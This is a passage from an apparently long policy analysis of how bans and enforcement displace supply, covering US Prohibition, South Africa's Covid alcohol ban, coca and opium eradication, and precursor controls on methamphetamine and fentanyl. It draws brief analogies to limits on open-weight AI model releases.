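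Historians generally accept that drinkers moved from beer toward spirits during Prohibition, but they disagree about how far. Thornton says that people drank more spirits in absolute terms than before, while Blocker says that spirits made a dramatic comeback without regaining their earlier volume. Thornton also puts the strength of a typical Prohibition-era drink at 150 percent or more of normal, but this figure is based on estimates rather than a systematic sample of bottles. Whatever shift took place didn't outlast the ban. By Kyvig's figures, spirits supplied about 37 percent of the alcohol Americans drank in 1911–15 and 30 percent in 1934. Beer had an advantage in 1934 because Congress had legalised a weak version in the spring of 1933, months before full repeal.

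Switching to stronger drinks doesn't necessarily raise the danger ratio *k*, because someone who replaces a pint of beer with a small whiskey may take in the same amount of alcohol. The danger comes from misjudging the dose and from any other harmful substances in the bottle.

Some bootleg liquor was poisonous, and government policy made the problem worse. Federal rules had long required manufacturers to add toxic substances to industrial alcohol to stop people from drinking it untaxed. In the mid-1920s, after bootleggers had learned to redistil it, officials ordered manufacturers to add much more methanol, which can blind or kill and is nearly impossible to remove by distilling.

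Estimates of deaths from poisoned liquor vary widely. Charles Norris, New York City's chief medical examiner, claimed that it killed 11,700 Americans in 1927. Another estimate puts deaths from the federal additives at 1,600 or more a year. Thornton quotes a historian's figures of 1,064 deaths from poisoned liquor in 1920 and 4,154 in 1925. Fisher wrote, on the word of an unnamed informant, that bootleg drink was ten times as poisonous as legal medicinal liquor. If all illegal alcohol had been ten times as dangerous as legal alcohol and *d* was 0.65, total harm from drinking would have risen more than sixfold. The fall in cirrhosis deaths and the arrest figures show no sign of an increase near that size.

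Jacks and colleagues made the most careful measurement, using repeal instead of the ban itself. Cities and counties legalised alcohol sales at different times after 1933, which let the researchers compare deaths in 946 cities between 1933 and 1936, accounting for lasting differences between cities and for national trends. In cities that legalised sales, deaths from accidents other than car crashes fell by 11.6 percent, or about 3,277 deaths a year across urban America.

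They attribute the fall mainly to fewer poisonings, which is likely but not certain, because the category also includes causes such as lightning strikes and attacks by venomous animals, and the city records don't list poisonings separately. In Ohio, which has more detailed records, deaths recorded as "other acute poisonings" fell by 30 percent after repeal, but the whole state legalized alcohol at once, so there is no comparison group. A separate analysis of 360 larger cities over a longer period suggests that the benefit of repeal was no longer detectable by the fourth year.

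The same researchers had earlier found that infant mortality rose by 2.40 deaths per 1,000 births when counties legalised alcohol. They estimate that repeal caused 4,493 additional infant deaths a year, more than the 3,277 deaths it prevented in cities. By these estimates, Prohibition was still reducing total deaths when it ended, even with a poisonous alcohol supply.

The margin is thin, however. The infant estimate covers the whole country, while the accident estimate covers only cities with more than 10,000 people, where about half the population lived. If repeal prevented accidental deaths elsewhere at even 40 percent of the urban rate, the accidental deaths prevented would outnumber the added infant deaths. Jacks and colleagues note that they also couldn't count later deaths from chronic disease among people who drank more because alcohol was legal, which would add to the deaths caused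 by repeal.

The infant study is also evidence of displacement across county borders. An earlier version, *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (2017), found that infant mortality rose by 4.0 percent in counties that went wet and by 4.7 percent in neighbouring counties that stayed dry. The most likely explanation is that people in dry counties bought alcohol next door, so a local ban did little for them once there was a legal supplier nearby.

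Illegal sellers also caused harm through violence. Kyvig cites an estimate that rival gangs killed 215 criminals in Chicago between September 1923 and October 1926. In *Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol* (1999), Miron found that homicide rates rose when governments enforced alcohol and drug bans more strongly, and argues that enforcement was the cause. National Prohibition can't explain the whole rise in murder, though. Thornton's own figures for large cities show homicides increasing from 5.6 per 100,000 people in the 1900s to 8.4 in the 1910s and 10 in the 1920s. Nearly two-thirds of that increase came before the 1920s, although state alcohol bans and a federal narcotics law may have contributed to it. Jacks and colleagues found no significant change in homicide after repeal in their main analysis, but their study of larger cities suggests a temporary fall of about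 15 percent.

### South Africa's five-week ban

South Africa banned alcohol sales several times during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Alcohol, Violence and Injury-Induced Mortality* (Barron, Parry and colleagues, 2024) studies a nationwide ban that the government introduced without warning in 2020. Drinkers had little chance to stock up, so the researchers could more confidently attribute a sudden change in deaths to the ban.

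"Alcohol, Violence and Injury-Induced Mortality: Evidence from a Modern-Day Prohibition" found that South Africa's ban reduced deaths from injuries by at least 14 percent over its five weeks. Violent crime also dropped sharply, whereas bootlegging in the United States had led to gang wars. Five weeks may be too short for criminal groups to organise a new market and fight over it.

Other Covid restrictions could also have reduced injuries, since a curfew keeps people off the roads and out of bars. A study by Moultrie and colleagues, reported by Medical Brief, helps separate their effect from that of the alcohol ban. Unnatural deaths were significantly below normal in every period when the government fully banned the sale of alcohol to take home. In periods without a full ban, they generally weren't, however long the curfew lasted.

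Barron and colleagues regard 14 percent as a lower bound on alcohol's contribution to injury deaths. A sales ban doesn't end drinking, because people can use what they have at home, brew their own or buy illegally. We can't tell from injury deaths how much of this went on, but we can use them to put a limit on the harm it did. Suppose alcohol was normally responsible for 28 percent of injury deaths. A fall of 14 percent would then mean that the ban removed half of alcohol's harm, so *dk* was 0.5. If alcohol was responsible for 56 percent, the ban removed only a quarter and *dk* was 0.75. In either case, illegal and home-made drink replaced some but not all of the harm.

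### Prices and the length of a ban

Economists have studied how drinkers respond to prices far more often than how they respond to bans. Wagenaar, Salois and Komro (2009) pooled 1,003 estimates from 112 studies and found average price elasticities of −0.46 for beer, −0.69 for wine and −0.80 for spirits. Heavy drinkers respond less, with an average elasticity of −0.28.

These figures come mostly from modest price changes, and multiplying them by a large price change can give impossible results. Jacks and colleagues cite estimates that Prohibition made alcohol at least five times as expensive. At an elasticity of −0.5, that 400 percent increase would cut consumption by 200 percent. The usual solution is to assume that each proportional rise in price has the same proportional effect, so if the price is *m* times its old level and the elasticity is *D*, consumption is *m*^*D* times its old level.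 At five times the old price, consumption falls to 5^−0.5, or about 45 percent, of its old level, which is between Miron and Zwiebel's estimates for the early and later years.

Heavy drinkers' consumption, with an elasticity of −0.28, falls only to 64 percent. Heavy drinkers, who did the most damage to themselves and others, would therefore have made up a larger share of the remaining market. This would raise *k* even if bootleg liquor were as pure as legal liquor.

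Prices may also have risen less than fivefold, at least for some drinks. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concludes that the ban had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. Miron suggests that demand was insensitive to price, that illegality made alcohol more attractive, or that prices didn't rise much because bootleggers could cheaply avoid taxes and regulations. He finds some support for the last of these. By Fisher's figures, corn whiskey cost 2.5 times as much in 1928 as in 1916, and part of that increase was general inflation. At an elasticity of −0.5, a 2.5-fold price increase would leave consumption at 63 percent of its old level.

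The elasticity formula for *d* would have been a poor guide in 1920 because it would have predicted almost no displacement. It depends on the share of the market that unrestricted suppliers already hold, and bootleggers held very little when the ban began. The formula leaves out suppliers who enter the market because of the restriction. Smugglers needed time to set up routes, and distillers needed time to build stills and find customers. Prohibition lasted for years, long enough to show how sellers respond, but South Africa's five-week ban ended before much of this could happen, so its result mostly shows how drinkers react when supply suddenly shrinks.

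An early measurement can therefore badly mislead. Someone who studied Prohibition in its first year might have put *d* at 0.3 and declared the ban a success, but on the same researchers' estimates the eventual figure was at least twice that. A limit on model releases could also look successful at first if rival developers needed a year or two to train replacements. If a good substitute is already available to download, displacement could be high from the first day.

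Demand can change during a long ban as well. Kyvig reports that Americans didn't return to their 1911–15 level of drinking until 1970, and suggests that Prohibition lowered consumption for decades after it ended. Miron and Zwiebel put the recovery much earlier, within about ten years of repeal. They may be measuring from a lower starting point, since drinking had probably fallen before the ban began.

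## Coca, cocaine and opium: eradication and interdiction

Studies of drug crops can show whether a restriction moves an activity to another country, which studies of neighbouring streets can't detect. Governments attack the supply of cocaine and heroin mainly by destroying coca bushes or opium poppies in the field (eradication) and by seizing drugs in transit and breaking up laboratories and routes (interdiction). Critics say that both just push the trade elsewhere. They call this the balloon effect, because squeezing one end of a balloon makes the other end bulge.

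### Why economists expect the crop to move

Windle and Farrell (2012) point out in *Popping the Balloon Effect* that squeezing a balloon doesn't change the amount of air in it, so the metaphor is accurate only if the displacement rate *d* is exactly 1. They think the metaphor misleads, and they also describe a more pessimistic version in which the balloon grows when poked, because police catch the inept traffickers and leave the capable ones with a bigger share of the market.

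The standard example of the balloon effect is coca in the Andes. *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell 2015) cites descriptive evidence that eradication in Peru and Bolivia in the 1990s pushed cultivation into Colombia, and that eradication in Colombia pushed it back to Peru and Bolivia in the 2000s, while the total area stayed the same. This fits the balloon effect but doesn't prove it, since nobody knows how much coca farmers would have planted without eradication.

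The economic explanation is that when a government destroys part of the crop, the price rises and farmers elsewhere plant more. They can do so cheaply where land is plentiful and nobody has clear title to it. Buyers hardly cut back, because the crop makes up so little of the drug's final price.

Demand for coca responds very little to its farm price, based on figures in Mejía, Restrepo and Rozo (2017), *On the Effects of Enforcement on Illegal Markets*. A hectare of Colombian coca yields about 1.2 kg of cocaine per harvest, worth about $4,200 at the farm, or $3,500 per kilogram. The same kilogram sells for about $150,000 on American streets, so if the farm price doubles and traffickers pass on the extra $3,500, the retail price rises by 2.3 percent. At a retail elasticity of −0.5, users then buy about 1.2 percent less cocaine, which makes the elasticity of demand for the crop only about −0.012.

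The earlier formula, *d* = *es* / (*es* + |*D*|), then gives a very high displacement rate. Colombia grew nearly 70 percent of Andean coca in the period that Mejía and colleagues studied, so the share *s* grown elsewhere was about 0.3. If the supply elasticity *e* of farmers outside Colombia is 1, *d* is 0.96, and if it is only 0.2, *d* is still 0.83.

A company that builds a product on an open-weight model is like a cocaine trafficker buying coca leaf. The model costs little or nothing, and most of the budget goes to engineers and computing. If a limit on releases made the model somewhat more expensive to obtain, the company would probably pay more or switch models before dropping the product.

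### Drug prices and drug money

Estimates of how users respond to retail prices vary a good deal. *Can Price Get the Monkey Off Our Back?* (Gallet, 2014) analysed 462 estimates and found that demand for marijuana responded less to price than demand for cocaine or heroin. *The price elasticity of demand for illicit drugs* (Payne, Manning and colleagues, 2020) reports Gallet's pooled elasticity as −0.33. Its own average, from 35 studies, was −0.9, with −0.94 for heroin and −0.84 for cocaine.

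The two reviews differ mainly because they measure different things. About half of the studies that Gallet pooled measure whether people use a drug at all, while Payne and colleagues include only studies of how much they use. When the price rises, some people quit and the rest use less, so the full response is the sum of the two effects. For marijuana, Payne and colleagues report elasticities between −0.002 and −0.69 for whether people use it and an average of −0.79 for how much they use, which would put the total between about −0.8 and −1.5. Demand for drugs may therefore be more sensitive to price than the −0.5 that many economists assume. However, several of the larger estimates come from experiments in which people said what they would buy at hypothetical prices.

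The exact value matters because of an argument by Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*. Enforcement raises traffickers' costs, and competition passes those costs on to users. If the price rises by a small percentage Δ*c* and the elasticity of demand is *ε*, total spending on the drug changes by

Δ*R* = (1 + *ε*)Δ*c*.

When *ε* is between 0 and −1, a price increase raises spending even though people use less. For a larger change, such as a doubling of the price, the constant-elasticity rule from the last section gives the following results.

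| Elasticity | Consumption | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| −0.33 (Gallet's pooled figure) | 20% lower | 59% higher |
| −0.5 (Becker and colleagues) | 29% lower | 41% higher |
| −0.9 (Payne and colleagues) | 46% lower | 7% higher |
| −1.2 (for illustration) | 56% lower | 13% lower |

In a competitive market, traffickers spend what they earn on staying in business, including concealment, bribes and guns. So when demand is inelastic, tougher enforcement draws more resources into the trade. Becker and colleagues conclude that, in such a market, enforcement isn't worthwhile even if it costs the government nothing, unless society would be better off without the drug use it prevents. It's not enough for that use to be worth less to society than users pay for it. They prefer legalising and taxing drugs, since a tax raises the price without making production more wasteful.

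People who think heroin does more harm than good can accept all of this and still favour enforcement. But the argument is a problem for any test based on quantities alone. A restriction can reduce overdoses and addiction, which depend on how much people use, while increasing gang violence and corruption, which also depend on how much money there is to fight over.

### Spraying coca in Colombia

In 2006, Colombia agreed to stop spraying coca from the air within 10 km of its border with Ecuador, which had complained that the herbicide was damaging health and the environment on its side. Colombia resumed some spraying there at the end of that year and stopped completely in 2008, after Ecuador sued. Farmers just outside the 10 km band still risked losing their crops, so Mejía and colleagues could use the band's edge as a natural experiment.

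The study divided the region into cells of one square kilometre and tracked coca by satellite from 2000 to 2010. It compared cells just inside and just outside the band, and separately matched cells inside the band with cells 10 to 20 km from the border that had a similar history of coca and spraying. Outside the band, planes were about 10 percentage points more likely to spray a given cell, and farmers grew 0.22 to 0.3 hectares less coca per square kilometre. Since a square kilometre is 100 hectares, that difference in spraying amounts to about 10 hectares per square kilometre, so it took 33 to 45 hectares of spraying to reduce coca by one hectare.

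The United States paid about $750 per hectare sprayed, and Colombia spent $2.20 for each American dollar. This puts the joint cost at $79,200 to $108,000 for each hectare of coca removed, compared with a crop value of $4,200 per harvest.

The true effect on total cultivation was probably even smaller. Suppose each side of the line has 100 hectares of coca, and spraying leads farmers to move 10 hectares across it. The unsprayed side now has 20 hectares more than the sprayed side, but the total is still 200. Mejía and colleagues suggest this as one reason the comparison at the line gave the larger estimate. Neither comparison would detect new planting in Peru, or an equal increase in planting on both sides caused by higher prices.

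To estimate the effect on users, the researchers used an economic model from earlier work. In that model, removing 1 percent of Colombia's coca, or about 800 hectares, reduces cocaine in the United States by 12.5 kg. That land would have produced 960 kg per harvest. Even if only half of that was bound for the United States, other supply would have replaced about 97 percent of it. Some of the replacement would come from other countries and some from processors who extract more cocaine from each hectare. The model thus implies a nearly complete balloon effect, but this result depends on the model's assumptions and nobody has observed it directly.

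On these figures, the United States would spend at least $1.6 million on spraying to keep one kilogram of cocaine off its streets. Mejía and colleagues cite much lower costs for other policies: $175,000 for interdiction in Colombia, $68,750 for prevention and $8,250 for treatment.

### Trafficking routes and seizures

Dell studied what happens when a government cracks down on trafficking routes instead of crops. Mexico's National Action Party (PAN) led a national campaign against drug traffickers from late 2006, and its mayors contributed. Places that elect PAN mayors by large margins differ from others in many ways, but luck largely decides very close elections. Dell therefore compared municipalities where the PAN barely won mayoral elections between 2007 and 2010 with those where it barely lost.

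To find out where the drugs went, Dell built a model of Mexico's road network in which traffickers take the cheapest route from producing areas to the American border. In the model, a narrow PAN victory raises the cost of crossing a municipality, so traffickers go around it. When a municipality gained a predicted route, the value of drugs seized there rose by 18 percent. Dell hadn't used seizures to predict the routes, so this increase is good evidence that traffic moved.

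However, Dell declined to estimate what share of the drugs moved and what share traffickers stopped shipping, because that would have required doubtful assumptions about cultivation and seizure rates. Dell thinks a large, lasting fall in drug use is unlikely, partly because the quantity of Mexican heroin in the American market rose during the crackdown.

The effect on violence was clearer. Municipalities where PAN narrowly won had 27 to 33 more drug-related killings per 100,000 people each year than those where it narrowly lost. More than 85 percent of the drug-related violence consisted of traffickers killing each other. Dell attributes the increase to rivals trying to take over areas after crackdowns weakened the groups that controlled them. Violence also spread along the new routes. The chance of a drug-related killing there in a given month rose from 4.8 to 6.2 percent, but these increases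 were typically much smaller than those in the places with the crackdowns.

Most of the added harm in Mexico was therefore in places where the government had cracked down. The *dk* test doesn't include such harm, so a full account has to add whatever harm the restriction itself causes.

Seizures in one country can also cause violence in another. Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo examined this in *Scarcity without Leviathan* (2020) and summarised the paper in a Cato Institute research brief. In 2006, Colombia shifted from eradicating coca to seizing cocaine and destroying laboratories. Annual seizures rose from 127 tonnes in 2006 to 203 in 2009, and the supply of Colombian cocaine fell from 522 tonnes to 200. The US street price rose from about $135 to $185 per pure gram.

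Mexico's own crackdown began at about the same time, so the researchers couldn't just compare the years before and after. They used month-to-month changes instead, since a big seizure in Colombia should affect Mexico mainly by making cocaine scarce. A 1 percent increase in Colombian seizures raised the homicide rate across Mexico by 0.06 to 0.09 percent, and by 0.12 to 0.16 percent in the areas nearest the American border. Among places where cartels operated, killings increased only in those with at least two, which fits the theory that scarcity made the trade more lucrative and rivals fought over the proceeds. The researchers attribute 10 to 14 percent of the increase in Mexico's homicide rate from 2006 to 2009 to the fall in Colombian supply. *The Logic of Violence in Drug War* (Castillo and Kronick, 2020) uses a theoretical model to reach a similar conclusion, that seizures can raise traffickers'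 profits and higher profits fuel violence.

The same figures allow a very rough estimate of displacement. Colombia supplied nearly 70 percent of the world's cocaine, so a 62 percent fall in its supply removed about 43 percent of the total. A price rise of 37 percent would reduce consumption by 15 percent at an elasticity of −0.5, or by 23 percent at −0.84. If consumption elsewhere fell as much as in the United States, other sources replaced about half to two-thirds of the lost cocaine. The supply estimates are uncertain and the price may have risen partly for other reasons, but *d* seems to have been well below the level that the model implies for spraying. One likely reason is that a finished shipment costs a trafficker far more to replace than the leaf alone, because it also includes the processing, protection and transport.

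### The Taliban's opium ban

For a few years the Taliban came close to stopping the drug trade in Afghanistan, which Colombia and Mexico never did within their own borders. The Taliban outlawed poppy growing and all narcotics in April 2022, when Afghanistan had been producing around 80 percent of the world's illicit opium. Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026) gives the latest estimates from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime.

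| | Area under poppy | Opium production |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | About 232,000 hectares | Around 80% of world supply |
| 2025 | About 10,000 hectares | About 300 tonnes |
| 2026 | More than 43,000 hectares | Just under 1,500 tonnes |

By 2025, Afghan farmers had cut the area under poppy by 96 percent. Hürriyet Daily News' *Afghanistan opium poppy cultivation surges despite gov’t ban* (2026) notes that Afghanistan lost its place as the leading producer to Myanmar. This change in ranking is almost no evidence that production was displaced, as the balloon effect would predict. Afghan production fell so far that a country with a twentieth of Afghanistan's former output could have overtaken it without planting any more poppy.

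A better test is how much other countries would have had to grow to replace the loss. If Afghanistan produced 80 of every 100 tonnes before the ban and its output fell in line with area, the world lost about 77 tonnes. Other countries had been producing 20 tonnes and would have needed to produce 97, nearly five times as much. Doubling their output would have replaced only about a quarter of the loss.

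So *d* was probably low for opium in the first few years, although the formula would predict a rate close to 1 for such a cheap crop. The formula works best when a restriction removes a small part of the market. Growers elsewhere can fill a small gap by planting a few more fields, but replacing most of the world's supply takes more land, labour and buyers than they can find in a season or two. This result applies to the crop, not to the harm to users. Traders can sell opium from stocks after a bad harvest, and heroin users can switch to synthetic opioids, which poppy surveys don't cover.

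The ban has also begun to weaken at home. In July 2026, Pajhwok Afghan News' *Opium production in Afghanistan falls by 95pc since 2023* (2026) still cited UN figures that suggested the ban was a lasting success. Three months later, the UN reported that the area under poppy had more than quadrupled in a year. Some farmers now hide poppies in cereal fields, and the authorities say they destroyed 22,000 hectares in 2026. The UN blames deepening poverty, according to the Associated Press' *UN reports a sharp rise in Afghanistan poppy cultivation despite Taliban ban* (2026). Farmers interviewed in Bjelica's *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (2026) described debt, failed crops and a lack of alternatives. An Afghan official rejected the UN's findings, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *UNODC reports rise in opium poppy cultivation, production in Afghanistan* (2026).

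Even after this rebound, the area under poppy is 81 percent smaller than before the ban. That is a much larger reduction than Colombia achieved by spraying, but the ban seriously harmed poor farmers who had few other ways to earn a living.

### The reply to the balloon effect

Windle and Farrell accept that displacement happens but think that people who use the balloon metaphor exaggerate it and ignore its opposite, diffusion of benefits. They list ten kinds of displacement and pair each with a corresponding kind of diffusion.

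| What changes | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Traffickers take another route | They use other routes less too |
| Time | Dealers work different hours | They deal less at other hours too |
| Type of crime | Traffickers switch to another drug | They also trade less in other drugs |
| Method | Smugglers hide drugs in a new way | They give up other hiding methods too |
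| Target | Couriers use a similar airport | They avoid similar airports too |
| Before enforcement | Offenders move in advance | Offenders stop in advance |
| After enforcement | The trade returns at a higher level | Uncertainty delays its return |
| Offenders | Recruits replace those arrested | Arrests put off potential recruits |
| Market price | Higher prices attract new producers | A shrinking market leads farmers to accept help with legal crops |
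| Other agencies | Apparent failure discourages them | Success encourages them |

The list is useful because most evaluators check only the first row. But Windle and Farrell illustrate it mainly with hypothetical cases, and their evidence on how often displacement occurs comes from reviews of general crime prevention, such as those in the section on hot spots. The two sides of a row also needn't be equally likely. A shortage reliably raises the price, which draws in new producers, but the other side of that row has no equally reliable mechanism.

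They also object to the idea that enforcement "merely" moves traffickers. A group that has to relocate needs new routes, contacts and security, and the new place is presumably worse for business, or the group would have been there already. Some groups will collapse, others will carry on at a lower level, and those that adapt will face heavy costs. If these costs were large, though, they should raise drug prices. Dell cites a study by Kuziemko and Levitt, which found that a fifteenfold rise in the number of people imprisoned for drug offences in the United States between 1980 and 2000 raised cocaine prices by only 5 to 15 percent.

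Displacement can also be useful if it moves the trade somewhere less harmful. Windle and Farrell retell a story in which a civil servant warned a European interior minister that preventing crime might just move it, and the minister replied, "Try to displace it as far as the border." Thailand nearly eliminated its opium production and benefited, even if farmers in Laos then planted more. A country that restricts its own open-weight models can't count on the same advantage, because its residents can still download foreign ones.

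Windle and Farrell's last argument is that critics use the wrong comparison. The drug trade has grown despite decades of enforcement, but better farming methods, cheaper transport and more open borders would have made it grow anyway. Their "containment hypothesis" is that the trade would be considerably larger if governments had done nothing. This is the right comparison, but they concede that nobody can know how large the trade would have been. Without that figure, neither the trade's growth nor the hypothesis can show whether enforcement worked. Natural experiments provide some evidence. One small example is the unsprayed band in Colombia, where farmers who faced one less kind of enforcement grew slightly more coca.

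### Lasting effects and violence

Recent reviews are less favourable to enforcement. The Global Initiative (2025) examined six major disruptions to drug markets, including the police operation against the encrypted phone network Sky ECC in the Netherlands and the collapse of Mexico's Beltrán-Leyva cartel. It found some short-term displacement of trafficking routes but no demonstrable lasting effect on drug markets in any of the six. This suggests that a single disruption, even a large one, sets a drug market back only briefly. The containment hypothesis could still be true, because a market can recover from one police operation and still be smaller than it would be with no policing.

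Good measurements are scarce. *The impact of arrest and seizure on drug crime and harms*, an Australian review, found just 13 evaluations of supplier arrests and seizures that met its standards.

There is more research on violence. *The impact of drug-related law enforcement activity on serious violence and homicide* (Wadsworth, Pardal and colleagues, 2025) is a review of 33 studies for the British government. Studies linked more violence to crop eradication (five of six studies), drug seizures (all three), military operations (all three) and arresting or killing gang leaders (six of seven). But four of the seven studies of sustained enforcement in a particular neighbourhood or against a particular group found less violence, which is consistent with the hot-spot evidence.

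These counts make the evidence look stronger than it is. Wadsworth and colleagues rated two of the five unfavourable eradication studies as low quality. A third, which they rated as high quality, found a sharp rise in killings of local activists under a Colombian programme in which communities agreed to replace coca with legal crops. Those killings are a serious harm, but they aren't evidence about spraying or forced eradication. The three seizure studies all concern violence in Mexico, and one is the study by Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo. Most of the research comes from countries where armed groups already controlled territory, and the Global Initiative likewise found that enforcement tended to worsen violence where the state was weak.

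## Controls on the chemicals used to make methamphetamine and fentanyl

Farmers can grow coca and opium poppies in many countries, but producers of methamphetamine and fentanyl, which are synthetic, need particular chemicals called precursors. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) explains that the usual precursors for methamphetamine come from a large-scale industrial process that few manufacturers run. That makes them a chokepoint, an input that many producers need and few suppliers can provide, much as advanced chips are for AI developers. If other suppliers are scarce, the displacement rate *d* should be low.

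### The supply shock of 1995

In mid-1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two large companies whose precursor chemicals were reaching methamphetamine producers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, one such company had bought about 191 tonnes of precursors in the 17 months to May 1995, and most of it went to traffickers. Agents seized more than 25 tonnes from three companies during the rest of 1995.

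In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) treated the sudden shortage as a natural experiment. They mainly compared prices, purity, medical records and arrests before and after it, because they had no unaffected region to use as a control.

| Measure | Change | Return to earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Nearly, within 18 months |
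| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Nearly, within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Nearly, within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Nearly, within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55 percent, but there was no evidence that property or violent crime fell substantially. By the end of 1996, other suppliers had replaced nearly all of the lost supply, so *d* was close to 1.

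The largest fall therefore exaggerates the benefit. Reuter and Caulkins (2003) make this point about an earlier study of hospital admissions in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, arguing that the benefit depends on the total effect over time. If admissions halved at once and then rose steadily back to their old level over 18 months, the shock prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. That is a good return on closing two companies, but it would be a poorer return on a permanent regulation, which continues to burden legitimate buyers after traffickers have found a way around it.

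Reuter and Caulkins also looked for a 1995 shock in other data. Emergency-room reports involving methamphetamine fell by 31 percent nationally while those for other drugs rose by 6 percent, which suggests something specific to methamphetamine had changed. But a national price series showed no increase that year. A tripling in price that lasted even a few months should have shown up in the quarterly figures, so the price spike is less certain than the fall in medical harm. A new federal regulation on precursors also took effect in August 1995, and the before-and-after figures don't distinguish its effect from that of the closures.

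### Limits on cold medicines

Producers responded to each new federal law by switching to a source it didn't cover. A 1988 law regulated precursors in bulk powder but not in tablets. A 1993 law restricted some tablets, and laws in 1996 and 2000 tightened the limits but exempted blister packs. Many people running home laboratories came to use ordinary cold medicines from pharmacies.

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much of these medicines a customer could buy and required shops to keep them out of customers' reach. Most also required identification, and 24 required a log of purchasers. The states acted at different times, so Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that already had a law with those that didn't, while accounting for national changes and each state's own trend.

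The laws reduced the number of laboratories that police discovered by 36 percent. The true fall may have been larger, since some police departments used the logs to find laboratories they would otherwise have missed. Production capacity fell by about 26 percent, because the laws mainly affected smaller laboratories.

Drug use didn't measurably change. The researchers found no significant effect on methamphetamine prices, positive drug tests among employees and hospital patients, or drug arrests. If anything, purity rose slightly. The researchers suggest that users switched to methamphetamine from outside their state.

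The drug tests are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The DEA estimated that domestic laboratories with a capacity below ten pounds supplied 35 percent of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004. Even if nobody had replaced the lost supply, cutting these laboratories' output by 26 percent would have reduced total use by only about 9 percent, which is close to the smallest change the workplace tests could have detected. The tests also respond weakly to changes in quantity, because a person who takes half as much still tests positive for nearly as long. Dobkin and colleagues accept that the laws may have affected too small a share of the supply to matter.

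The better evidence of displacement comes from Mexico. Between 2004 and 2006, the amount of methamphetamine seized at the south-western border rose by 19 percent and the number of laboratories seized in Mexico rose by 35 percent. By one estimate, the share of the American market supplied by large laboratories, most of them in Mexico, fell from 80 percent to 65 percent because of competition from small domestic ones, then returned to 80 percent after the state laws. Seizures also depend on how hard police look, but all three figures are consistent with displacement. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker reached a similar conclusion about stricter laws that required a prescription for the medicines. These laws reduced the number of small laboratories without affecting prices, and the researchers expected little effect on use because production could move out of state.

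A law that moves production without reducing use can still do some good. Home laboratories leave toxic waste in residential areas, and Dobkin and colleagues count their closure as a gain in itself. D'Este also links the closures to less crime, with an elasticity of 0.2 to 0.3, so 36 percent fewer laboratories would mean roughly 7 to 11 percent less crime. That is surprising, because the much bigger disruption of 1995 had no clear effect on crime. For Americans, the danger ratio *k* of the displaced production may have been below 1. The harm in Mexico also has to be counted, but no study cited here measured it.

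### Large laboratories in Mexico

Mexico then restricted precursors too, and the U.S. Department of Justice saw signs that traffickers there were running short of them. From 2006, some traffickers imported related chemicals that they could turn into the restricted ones. These imports were also illegal, but inspectors often didn't recognise the chemicals.

Mexican producers also adopted a different production method that let them make larger amounts of a purer drug. *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation* reports that most methamphetamine available in the United States was made this way by 2010. By 2016 the drug was typically 93 to 96 percent pure and prices were low and stable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drugs made in Mexican ‘superlabs’ are more potent than ever* (2017).

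Precursor controls may therefore have helped replace thousands of inefficient producers with a few very capable ones. They can't be the only cause, because traffickers were already bringing in more than half of the American supply from Mexico before the states restricted cold medicines. Large laboratories with cheap labour and established smuggling routes might have taken over the market anyway.

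### China's fentanyl ban

Governments usually ban drugs one at a time, which lets manufacturers sell a slightly altered version that isn't yet banned. In 2019 China closed this loophole for fentanyl by banning the whole class of related drugs.

Chinese suppliers switched to selling precursors, which the ban didn't cover, and producers in Mexico and British Columbia turned them into fentanyl. *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care* describes how international regulators then banned the two main precursors and suppliers began shipping alternatives. The Sinaloa and Jalisco cartels could expand quickly because they already had laboratories and smuggling routes for other drugs.

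American overdose deaths continued to rise, reaching nearly 10,000 a month between late 2021 and mid-2023, which shows that the ban failed to make fentanyl scarce for long. The rise doesn't prove that the ban was useless or harmful, because the pandemic began within a year of it and nobody knows how many people would have died without it. An earlier Chinese restriction on carfentanil, a very potent opioid, also had a brief effect at best. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh credited it with helping to reduce American overdose deaths in 2018, as Fortune (2026) reports, but deaths rose again in 2019.

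### Did a supply shock reduce overdose deaths?

American overdose deaths began to fall in mid-2023 after four decades of increases. *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* (Midgette and Reuter, 2026) reports that they dropped from about 110,000 a year in June 2023 to about 72,000 in August 2025, and that deaths involving fentanyl roughly halved.

*Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov and colleagues, 2026) argues that fentanyl became scarce, possibly because of action by the Chinese government. The purity of fentanyl powder fell from around 25 percent in mid-2023 to 11 percent at the end of 2024, and seizures fell too. Reddit users began complaining of shortages, and EMS1 reports that posts there mentioned a "drought" 10 to 15 times as often in 2023 as before.

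The researchers also looked at Canada, where deaths fell at about the same time. Canadian criminals make most of their country's fentanyl, so enforcement at the Mexican border shouldn't affect it, but they buy precursors from China, as the Mexican cartels do. The drop in Canadian deaths counts against explanations specific to the United States, though it can't rule out causes that both countries shared, such as the end of the pandemic.

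The theory can be right even though the street price of fentanyl didn't rise, because the powder became weaker. If a gram costs the same and its purity falls from 25 to 11 percent, each unit of fentanyl costs about 2.3 times as much. At an elasticity of −0.5, users would then consume 34 percent less fentanyl, and at the −0.94 that Payne and colleagues found for heroin, 54 percent less. Fentanyl deaths fell by more than a third over roughly the same period, so a shock of this size could plausibly account for most of the fall. Inter-American Dialogue's *The Surprising Factors Behind the Decline in the Fentanyl Epidemic* (2026) suggests another explanation for the steady price, which is that demand shrank along with supply.

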